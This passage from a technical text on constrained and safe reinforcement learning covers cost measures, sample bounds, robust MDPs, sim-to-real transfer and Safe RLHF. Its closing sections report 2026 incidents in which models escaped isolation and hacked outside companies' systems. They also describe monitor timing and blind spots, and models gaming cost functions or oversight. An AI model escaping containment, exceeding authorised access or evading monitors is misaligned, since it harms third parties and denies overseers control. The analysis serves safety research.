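In the table above, the PID multiplier's finished policies were over budget on almost twice as many tasks as PPO-Lag's. But Ji and colleagues also report that during training the PID version was more often safe than PPO-Lag and less often far over budget. The training comparison used a larger set of tasks, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the purpose of the extra terms. Based on this table, PPO-Lag is the better choice for a finished policy, though someone training on a real robot might pick the PID version.

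The final cost and the cost rate together don't show how the harm is distributed. AVaR measures the cost in the worst episodes. A measure from 2024, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averages it over episodes. It distinguishes a robot that brushes against an obstacle many times from one that stays pressed against it, a difference that may matter if the robot's motor can overheat.

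Consider three agents that each train for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step:

- Agent A has 150 isolated unsafe steps in each of its first 200 episodes and 15 in each one after that.
- Agent B has a single run of 24 unsafe steps in every episode.
- Agent C gets stuck against an obstacle for 200 steps in 5 per cent of episodes and is otherwise perfectly safe.

| Measure | A | B | C | Order, safest first |
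| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost of the final policy | 15 | 24 | 10 | C, A, B |
| Cost rate over training | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.010 | C, B, A |
| AVaR of the final policy, α = 0.1 | 15 | 24 | 100 | A, B, C |
| EMCC over training | 1 | 24 | 10 | A, C, B |

All three final policies meet a budget of 25, but their ranking differs under each of the four measures. The ranking also depends on the period measured. Calculating AVaR over all training episodes instead of for the final policy raises agent A's score from 15 to 150, which makes A the worst of the three.

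The cost rate also depends on when training stops. If agent A continues for another 9,000 episodes at a cost of 15 each, its cost rate falls from 0.042 to 0.018, even though it still took the 30,000 unsafe steps at the start. A fair comparison requires either training every agent for the same number of steps or comparing total costs.

### Where the unsafe steps happen

The choice among these measures depends on where the agent learns. Stooke and colleagues trained a four-legged robot for 40 million steps with a cost budget of 200 per episode. If each unsafe step adds one unit of cost, a robot that used its full budget in every episode would take eight million unsafe steps. In a simulator, those steps use only computing time, so the designer can ignore the cost rate and judge only the finished policy, by its average cost and its AVaR, provided that the policy behaves the same way on the real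 machine.

If the robot learns in a factory, each of those steps is a real contact with equipment or a person. Neither good final performance nor a theorem that the policy eventually becomes safe can make up for those contacts. In 2019, OpenAI described the goal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Nearly all the experiments in this section took place in simulators, and the agents had simulated accidents while learning.

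Ray and colleagues expect that people's behaviour will be too hard to simulate well, so developers will train more systems directly in the real world. One of their examples is a system that answers questions about medical emergencies. If it learned by trial and error with real users, its unsafe steps would be wrong answers to people who needed help.

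## Whether a policy that is safe in training stays safe in use

A policy that was safe at the end of training may be unsafe in use because the training data were finite, the designer deployed a different policy from the one that passed the test, the simulator was wrong, or the world changed after training.

### Errors from finite data

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.5 and estimates the short route's collision probability at 4.5 per cent, when it is really 5 per cent. It calculates an average cost of 0.9 per trip on that route, so it takes the route with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent. Its true expected cost is then about 0.56, which is over budget. With a planning budget of 0.45, it would have taken the short route half the time and stayed within 0.5. But if it had correctly estimated the probability at 5 per cent, the stricter budget would have lowered its reward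 from 5 to 4.5 when the original budget would have kept it within the limit.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data relaxed and strict feasibility each require. Their algorithm uses a simulator with the true transition probabilities to sample next states, drawing the same number for every state and action. It estimates the transition function from these samples and solves the constrained problem in the estimated model. With high probability, the resulting policy earns within ε of the best permitted reward. It may exceed the budget by up to ε under relaxed feasibility, but may not exceed it under strict feasibility.

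| | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest excess cost | ε | 0 |
| Budget used for planning | Raised by 3ε/8 | Lowered in proportion to ε(1 − γ)ξ |
| Samples, without constants and logarithms | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ξ²ε²) |

Learning a constrained MDP takes as many samples as learning an unconstrained one under relaxed feasibility, where the learned policy may violate the constraint slightly. It takes more under strict feasibility, where no violation is allowed, and the number depends on the Slater gap ξ, the margin by which the safest policy meets the constraint.

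Strict feasibility needs more samples because planning with a stricter budget loses reward. With N samples per state and action, the estimate of a policy's total cost has an error of order 1/√(N(1 − γ)³). Under relaxed feasibility, this error only has to be about ε. Under strict feasibility, the algorithm has to lower the planning budget by an amount Δ that covers the error, which loses about λ*Δ in reward, where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. Since λ* can be as large as 1/(ξ(1 − γ)), keeping the loss within ε requires Δ, and therefore the error, to be at most about ε(1 − γ)ξ. Replacing ε with this Δ in the formula for relaxed feasibility gives the formula for strict feasibility.

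With γ = 0.99, strict feasibility takes about 100 times as many samples as allowing small constraint violations when the Slater gap is 10, and about 10,000 times as many when the gap is 1. Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, because a small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy appear to exceed the budget.

The sample bounds also differ between relaxed and strict feasibility when the agent learns from its own episodes instead of a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives bounds of order SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) for strict feasibility. Both feasibility requirements apply only to the policy returned at the end.

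### Deploying a different policy

These algorithms return an equal mixture of many policies, and the guarantee for the mixture does not carry over to the last policy. Designers also like to remove randomness before deployment by always taking the most probable action. If the delivery robot has learned to take the short route with probability 0.51, it will then take that route every time, and its expected cost will rise from 0.51 to 1. If it has learned a probability of 0.49, it will always stay at the depot.

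Researchers can also test a method with different settings from those used in training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, trained simulated robots to push a box to a goal without touching obstacles. The learned policy only picks a nearby point to head for. A separate optimiser plans a path to that point, using Lagrange multipliers to penalise paths too close to an obstacle. A third program steers the robot along the path. During training, the multipliers stayed fixed to save computation and encourage exploration, and the robots sometimes hit obstacles. In the final tests, the optimiser adjusted the multipliers for each path, and the policy used its mean action instead of a random one.

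In those tests, the average cost was zero on four of the six tasks and below 0.5 on the other two, and the robots succeeded in 55 to 88 per cent of episodes. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement over training to the adjusted multipliers, but the switch to mean actions happened at the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. The system was safer than it appeared in training, whereas removing the randomness could make the delivery robot less safe than it appeared in training.

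They also tried the method on a real robot arm with ten arrangements of obstacles. The arm never incurred a cost and pushed the box to its goal in eight of the ten. TRPO-Lag also had zero cost on the same arrangements, but it never got the box to the goal. The optimiser needs 0.76 seconds to plan a path. A simulator can be paused during that time, but in the real world people and objects may move, and the method assumes that obstacles stand still.

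### A constraint that holds in every model

Even a policy that is an exact solution in the simulator may be unsafe in use if the simulator is wrong. If the real collision probability on the short route is 10 per cent instead of the simulated 5, a robot that takes that route half the time has an expected cost of 1, twice the budget.

A robust constrained MDP replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible ones, and the constraint must hold for all of them:

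maximise min over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π) subject to J_{c,P}(π) ≤ d for every P in 𝒫

Suppose the delivery robot's collision probability could be anywhere from 5 to 10 per cent. The short route could cost as much as 2 per trip, so it earns 5 per unit of worst-case cost, compared with 6 for the long route. The best robust policy takes the long route half the time and stays in the depot the other half, earning 3 instead of 5.

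Larger problems are much harder. The model with the lowest reward may differ from the model with the highest cost, so fixing the Lagrange multiplier no longer leaves a single ordinary MDP. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) showed that policy gradients can get stuck as a result. At some policies, a change that improves the objective in one model worsens the constraint in another by just enough to cancel the gain, so the algorithm stops even though a much better policy exists.

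Their remedy was to fix a target for the objective and reduce whichever was larger, the shortfall from the target or the excess over the budget. Each update then follows a single gradient, and the algorithm searches for the best target it can reach. They presented it as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP, but have since added an erratum saying that the main result is incorrect.

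Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give a counterexample to the property the proof relied on. It has three states, two actions and two possible models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the worse policy increases its cost, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard for robust constrained MDPs. With several constraints, even deciding whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard.

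These results hold even for rectangular uncertainty sets, in which an adversary picks the worst transition for each state and action separately. Rectangular sets usually make robust problems easier, though they can lead to overly cautious policies because they allow the worst case to occur at every state and action at once. They still make it easy to check a given policy, since dynamic programming quickly computes its worst-case cost. A designer can therefore train a policy by any method and then check whether it stays within budget for every transition model in the set.

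Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, prove a guarantee relative to a weaker benchmark than the true optimum. They show that the best policy may have to depend on how much of its budget it has used, even with a rectangular uncertainty set, so they add the remaining budget to the state. In one of their examples, a policy then exactly meets the constraint against an adversary that fixes its model before the episode, but violates it against one that can change the model in response to events. Their guarantee covers the adaptive adversary, and therefore the fixed one too.

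The algorithm needs on the order of SAH⁵/ε² samples from the simulator. Its policy exceeds the budget by at most ε in the worst case, and its reward is at most ε below that of the best policy that stays within the budget in every possible run. The guaranteed reward may be very small. With a budget of 0.5, the delivery robot can stay within the budget in every run only by staying in the depot, so the theorem would guarantee a reward of about zero.

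### From simulation to real robots

In robotics, engineers usually deal with an imperfect simulator by domain randomisation. They vary properties such as friction and mass at random and train one policy on all the variants. The policy has to meet the constraint on average over the variants. If half the simulated floors are slippery, and a robot falls once per episode on those and never on the rough ones, it meets a limit of 0.5 falls per episode. In a building where all the floors are slippery, it falls twice as often as the limit allows.

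The simulators can also share an error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the most rewarding action leads to a costly state with probability ½ + ε in every simulator and ½ + 2ε in reality. If the budget permits the simulated probability but nothing higher, every policy that domain randomisation produces is over budget in reality, however small ε is.

They proved that the real expected cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

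γL/(1 − γ) × the average distance between simulated and real transitions

Here L limits how fast a policy's future cost can change from one state to a nearby one. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99L, so small errors in the simulator can matter a great deal. Measuring the distance requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from how much predictions vary across several simulators with different properties. At each step, the simulators predict the next state, and SPiDR adds a multiple of the variance of their predictions to the cost. The policy learns to avoid movements whose predicted results vary widely, such as those just before a four-legged robot stumbles.

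If this penalty is large enough to cover the true gap between simulation and reality, a policy that meets the budget with the penalty also meets it in reality. However, simulators that all leave out the same effect may agree and still be wrong. The theory excludes this case by assuming that reality is close to the average simulator and that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. The designer must also choose the weight of the penalty, and a very large weight may leave no policy that meets the budget.

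As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on two real robots, five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Policies trained with SPiDR met the constraint on both robots. Those trained with domain randomisation met it in simulation but went far over it on the real machines. They also earned less reward on the car, which often overshot its target. With RAMU, a competing robust method, the Go1 followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling.

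SPiDR also met the constraint on six simulated tasks in which the test simulator differed from the training one. In one task, the training simulator left out some of the race car's physics, and SPiDR was the only method that met the constraint. This suggests that the penalty can help even where its assumptions are doubtful. On three of the tasks, eight simulators were enough to estimate disagreement, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

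These experiments show that a policy can be unsafe in training and safe in use, or the reverse. SPiDR set no limit on accidents while its policies learned in simulation, yet they were safe on the real robots. The policies trained with domain randomisation met the budget at the end of training but exceeded it as soon as they were used in the real world.

### Environments that change

An agent that learns on the real machine doesn't depend on a simulator, but its guarantee covers only the conditions in which it learned. The delivery robot could learn all summer with zero violation and settle on taking the short route half the time. If ice then doubles the collision probability, the same policy has an expected cost of 1.

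Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, surveys methods for staying safe when the environment changes and sorts them by how they adapt. Passive methods keep the agent in conditions it already knows, which works as long as the change leaves some of those conditions intact. Reactive methods update the policy as new data arrive. One, by Ding and Lavaei, restarts its learning at intervals and must be given in advance a limit on how much the environment will vary. Gradual drift can eventually affect every condition a passive method relies on, and a sudden change can do harm before a reactive method has updated the policy.

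Other methods try to identify the new conditions by inferring a hidden variable, such as the state of the road, and then choose behaviour that suits it. Tomashevskiy calls this quick adaptation, and calls it proactive if the agent also predicts how the hidden variable will change. For example, a car that can forecast ice may slow down before reaching it.

Nearly all the methods in the survey give only soft guarantees, which allow some violations. The two exceptions protect individual states with high probability, but the designer must specify in advance which states are dangerous. Most of the methods also assume that the environment changes slowly.

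The constraint itself may no longer be suitable when conditions change. A limit of 40 miles per hour that suits the test roads may be dangerously slow on a motorway and dangerously fast in snow. A policy could then stay within its budget even though the budget no longer measured the harm the designer had in mind.

How long an agent takes to adapt also affects safety, since a car that needs an hour to adjust to ice may crash in the first minute. In January 2026, Tomashevskiy knew of no work that treated the speed of adaptation as a constraint.

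### Evidence before and during use

To certify a policy for use, the designer can run exactly the version that will be deployed, with the same settings, on episodes that played no part in training. If no episode can cost more than B, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, states that after n independent test episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_c(π) ≤ average cost in the tests + B √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

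The robot trials above are far too few to support a strong conclusion. A robot that violated its constraint in a quarter of all trials would still have a 5.6 per cent chance of completing ten trials without a violation.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route in 40 per cent of episodes, so its expected cost is 0.4. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show with 95 per cent confidence that this is below 0.5 takes about 60,000 episodes, in which the robot would have about 1,200 collisions. Treating the average as normally distributed reduces this to about 2,100 episodes and 42 collisions, but the confidence level is then only approximate. A policy that uses the whole budget can't reliably pass such a test, however many episodes are run, so certification also requires giving up some reward.

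To avoid these collisions, a designer can estimate the cost of a new policy from records of an older, safer one. If the old policy took the short route in 10 per cent of episodes and the new one would take it in 40 per cent, each recorded trip on that route counts four times. The estimate is noisier because it uses fewer trips, and if the old policy never took the short route, the records contain no information about that route's dangers.

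Chandak, Thomas and others extended this approach to changing environments in 2020. According to Tomashevskiy, their algorithm estimates how a candidate policy would have performed in past episodes, extends the trend into the future, and replaces the current safe policy only if the candidate passes a statistical test. "Safe" here means performance improves, so the test doesn't check for harm that the reward leaves out. The forecast assumes that performance changes smoothly and in a straight line.

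Testing many candidate policies on the same data makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance. If each of twenty unsafe policies has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the outcomes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The designer should therefore choose a policy with one set of data and certify it with another.

No test before deployment covers later changes, so the designer also needs to monitor the policy in use and have something safer to switch to. Counting accidents is a slow way to monitor. If the share of episodes with a collision doubles from 2.5 to 5 per cent, it takes about 300 episodes, including 15 with collisions, before the data are 20 times as probable under the new rate as under the old. Near misses, or errors in the agent's predictions of the next state, give more data and can reveal a change before anyone is hurt.

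The fallback, such as SOOPER's prior policy, must also remain safe under the new conditions. The delivery robot can stop work and stay in the depot whatever happens on the pavements, but a car on a motorway can't rely on stopping, because stopping in traffic can cause a collision.

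## Who supplies the cost, and whether the formalism fits language-model agents

A policy that passes a certification test has kept low the cost that somebody chose to record. It has limited harm only to the extent that this cost matches the harm that matters. The cost may come from a contact sensor for a robot, while for a language model it usually comes from people's judgements of its answers, or from a neural network trained to predict those judgements.

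### Gaming the cost

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Wendl and colleagues state that keeping cost separate from reward prevents an agent from exploiting the reward function at the expense of safety. This is true only of harm that the cost function records, because the budget limits that harm no matter how much reward the agent could gain by causing more. A budget can even give the agent a reason to cause harm in ways that the cost function doesn't record.

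Suppose the delivery robot's contact sensor is at the front and misses three quarters of collisions when the robot reverses. The recorded cost of reversing along the short route is then 0.25 per trip, while the true cost is 1. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy according to the recorded costs is to reverse along the short route every time. The robot then earns a reward of 10 per episode instead of 5 and causes twice the permitted harm. An algorithm with zero violation would report every episode as safe. Without the budget, the robot would gain nothing by reversing.

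More data would not reveal a systematic error in the cost judgements. The confidence sets in the safety theorems allow for noise that averages out over many observations, but the theorems assume that the average observation equals the true cost. If every evaluator overlooks the same error in a medical answer, the answer will still look harmless after a million judgements.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the algorithm makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which treats this training as a constrained MDP. The state is the prompt and the conversation so far, the action is the response, and the reward is helpfulness. The constraints require a minimum level of harmlessness, for example by limiting toxic language, deception or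 breaches of privacy. People judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, two networks learned to predict their judgements, and a Lagrange multiplier balanced the two scores.

A learned cost network can be wrong in ways that a contact sensor can't, because training steers the language model towards whatever answers the network scores well. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite this weakness as a reason to avoid such networks. They build on a primal-dual method by Liu and colleagues, published earlier in 2026, that estimates the effect of each change to the model directly from human judgements. This removes the risk of exploiting a cost network, but the model's answers can still fool the human evaluators.

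The constraint in Safe RLHF is also an average over prompts. Suppose harmlessness runs from 0 to 1 and the required average is 0.95. If one prompt in a hundred is about poisons, a model that scores 0 on those prompts and 1 on everything else averages 0.99 and meets the constraint, although a user who asks only about poisons gets a dangerous answer every time.

Fine-tuning for AVaR, as in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, would give such answers more weight. But a learned cost is also least reliable in the tail, because the evaluators have seen the fewest examples of it. Suppose one answer in a thousand is dangerous and has a cost of 100, and the rest have a cost of 0. At α = 0.01 the AVaR is 10. If the cost network detects only half of the dangerous answers and training removes exactly those, the measured AVaR falls to 0 but the true AVaR falls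 only to 5. The true AVaR may end up higher than 5 if the undetected answers are also more helpful, since training will then make them more common.

### Staying safe while people judge the answers

Like other primal-dual methods, the one by Liu and colleagues can break the constraints while its multiplier adjusts. It also generates answers from slightly altered copies of the model to find out which changes help, and a copy may be unsafe even when the current model is safe. Chen and colleagues require every model that produces answers during training, including the altered copies, to satisfy all the constraints. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, combines human feedback with a logarithmic barrier like Ni and Kamgarpour's.

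The algorithm never observes a helpfulness or harmlessness score, so it has to infer scores from yes-or-no answers. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference x between their scores, usually through the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If 73 per cent of evaluators prefer the first response, the estimated difference between the two responses is about 1. Evaluators also judge responses singly, and if 60 per cent find one acceptable, the formula puts it about 0.4 above the threshold for acceptability. But if the evaluators are lenient and would accept 60 per cent of responses that only just reach the threshold, the response's true distance above it is zero.

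Before each update, the algorithm averages these estimates over many responses and subtracts an allowance for error, which gives a cautious estimate of each constraint's margin. It then makes copies of the model, each with its parameters moved a small distance μ in a random direction. Evaluators compare each copy's response with the original's. For a model with d adjustable parameters, the estimated gradient is

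(d/μ) × average of (estimated difference in score × direction of the change)

The large factor d/μ magnifies any noise in the judgements. The algorithm reduces this noise by giving the copy and the original the same random numbers, which keeps their responses identical until the two models sample different words. It also uses a new direction for every pair. With a single direction, as in Liu and colleagues' method, the estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one update, so it can't be used to show that the update is safe.

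Finally, the algorithm chooses a step small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half. Repeated halving could still bring a margin close to zero, but the barrier pushes back harder as the margin shrinks. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no margin falls below cη, where η is the barrier's weight and c decreases exponentially with the number of constraints. In the most favourable case, c is about 0.08 for one constraint and 0.00001 for three. The copies stay safe too, because μ is small compared with this minimum margin.

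The proof requires a starting model that is known to meet every constraint with some margin, such as one already trained on examples of good answers. It assumes that the designer knows how judgements depend on scores and how fast those scores can change with the parameters. It also assumes that when some constraints are close to failing, a small change to the model can improve all of them at once. This would be false if every change that reduced toxic language also led to more breaches of privacy.

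Under further assumptions, the final model comes within about ε of the best permitted helpfulness. The number of human judgements needed is of the order of

1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the first term doesn't depend on d. Ignoring constants, however, it is larger than the second term only when ε is below 1/d⁵, which is about 0.00003 for a model with just eight adjustable parameters.

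### Eight parameters and simulated judges

Chen and colleagues used the number eight in their language-model experiment. They froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters, and trained a small add-on. They ran each method for 300 updates with three random seeds.

| Method | Final helpfulness | Lowest safety margin | Updates with an unsafe model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
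| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | +0.025 | None |
| Liu and colleagues' primal-dual method | 2.94 | −0.51 | 43.5% |

Helpfulness started at 2.39. A third run, which ignored safety, reached a margin of about −0.9. None of ZO-LBPG's altered copies was unsafe either, so the experiment supports the claim that the barrier keeps the model within its limits during training, with some loss of helpfulness.

The experiment doesn't test whether those limits capture harm. Dai and colleagues' reward and cost networks supplied the hidden scores behind the simulated evaluators' judgements, and the same networks then measured how safe the trained models were. An answer that the cost network wrongly scored as harmless would have passed in both training and evaluation. The settings also imply about half a million judgements per update, or 157 million for the whole run, which is far more than a developer could collect from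 people.

### An agent that explores on purpose

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that limits on harmful trials may also miss a danger in the agent's objective. His argument starts from a difference between exploration methods.

If an ε-greedy agent's policy is safe without the random actions, the designer only has to make sure the environment can tolerate occasional random ones, which is an ordinary engineering problem.

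Hubinger argued that with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, exploration is part of what the policy learns, so the designer can no longer check a safe policy and a source of random actions separately.

A capable agent usually explores to get information that would help it achieve its objective, so its trials are deliberate.

An agent may learn a different objective from the one its designer intended. Suppose an agent trains in small mazes where a green arrow marks the exit. It may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits. If so, in a larger maze where the arrow is away from the exit, exploring helps the agent find the arrow sooner, but it has no reason to find out whether the designer wanted it to reach the arrow or the exit.

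Hubinger concluded that such exploration makes an agent more capable without correcting its objective. He thought that work on avoiding hazards, including Safety Gym, was valuable but did not solve this problem.

Another researcher replied that the argument mixed two kinds of exploration. A human-designed algorithm controls exploration between episodes, including through the bonus for randomness in policy-gradient methods. Within an episode, the policy may gather information, but ordinary training does not reward it for doing so to benefit later episodes. Hubinger accepted the distinction but said it blurs when an agent keeps learning during deployment. A developer of Safety Gym expected the boundaries between episodes to disappear eventually.

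The same critic objected that "safe exploration" in machine learning means avoiding accidental mistakes, and that an agent that does harm on purpose is a separate problem. He also pointed out that an agent uncertain about its objective would have a reason to investigate it. Hubinger agreed but replied that giving an agent the right uncertainty could be difficult.

A constrained MDP has one advantage here, because its limit applies to what the agent does, regardless of why. A collision has the same cost whether it results from a random movement or a plan. The limit therefore also covers deliberate exploration, provided that the cost function records the harm and the agent's cost estimates are sound. But an agent that plans is more likely than one that acts at random to find harmful behavior that the cost function misses, as in the example of driving backwards.

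### Incidents during training and testing

A chatbot's response only adds text to a conversation, which the developer can restart, but a language-model agent that runs programs or uses the internet can change things that nobody can reset. In 2026, several agents did so before they were released.

In July, OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had told them to target it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists four other services among the victims.

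OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The model had reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

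Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that someone had accidentally given them internet access, so they had not escaped from isolation. Anthropic later paused high-risk training, according to Tech Times UK's *Claude Tried to Hack Its Way Out of Anthropic's Sandbox* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, reports Meta's disclosure that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error.

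These accounts don't establish why the models acted as they did. But breaking into another company's systems takes a series of connected steps, which fits Hubinger's picture of purposeful exploration better than it fits random trial and error.

### Isolation compared with a constraint

Cutting off an agent's internet access limits harm the way a barrier around a factory robot does, by restricting what the agent's actions can affect. A cost constraint instead changes which actions the agent chooses. Because isolation needs no cost function, it also stops harms that nobody thought to record, as long as they would have to pass through the blocked connection.

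Isolation also suits events that are too rare to measure. If an agent breaks out in none of 1,000 test episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million training episodes would include about 3,000 breakouts. A budget for expected cost or AVaR is of little use if the designer can't estimate the rate more precisely than this.

However, isolation protects only while the barrier holds, and the July and September incidents show that capable models can find gaps in one. Isolation also doesn't protect against a dangerous answer that a person reads and acts on, the kind of harm Safe RLHF addresses. Isolation ends when the model is deployed with internet access. A constraint learned in training stays with the policy after deployment, although the policy may no longer satisfy it under the new conditions.

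Monitoring can catch some of what gets past a barrier. In the system OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, roughly every word, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This takes about 20 per cent as much computation as running the models being watched. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, enough time for about seven actions. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

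Like a learned cost function, a monitor can miss harm. If developers train a model to avoid alerts, it may learn to avoid detection instead of the harmful behaviour. OpenAI lists exploiting weaknesses in graders and oversight among the behaviours it is trying to reduce.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A theorem like that of Chen and colleagues could support the part of the argument about average harm during training, but the developer would still need separate evidence that the evaluators recognise harm and that the isolation works. OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to make such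 arguments as rigorous as those in aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.
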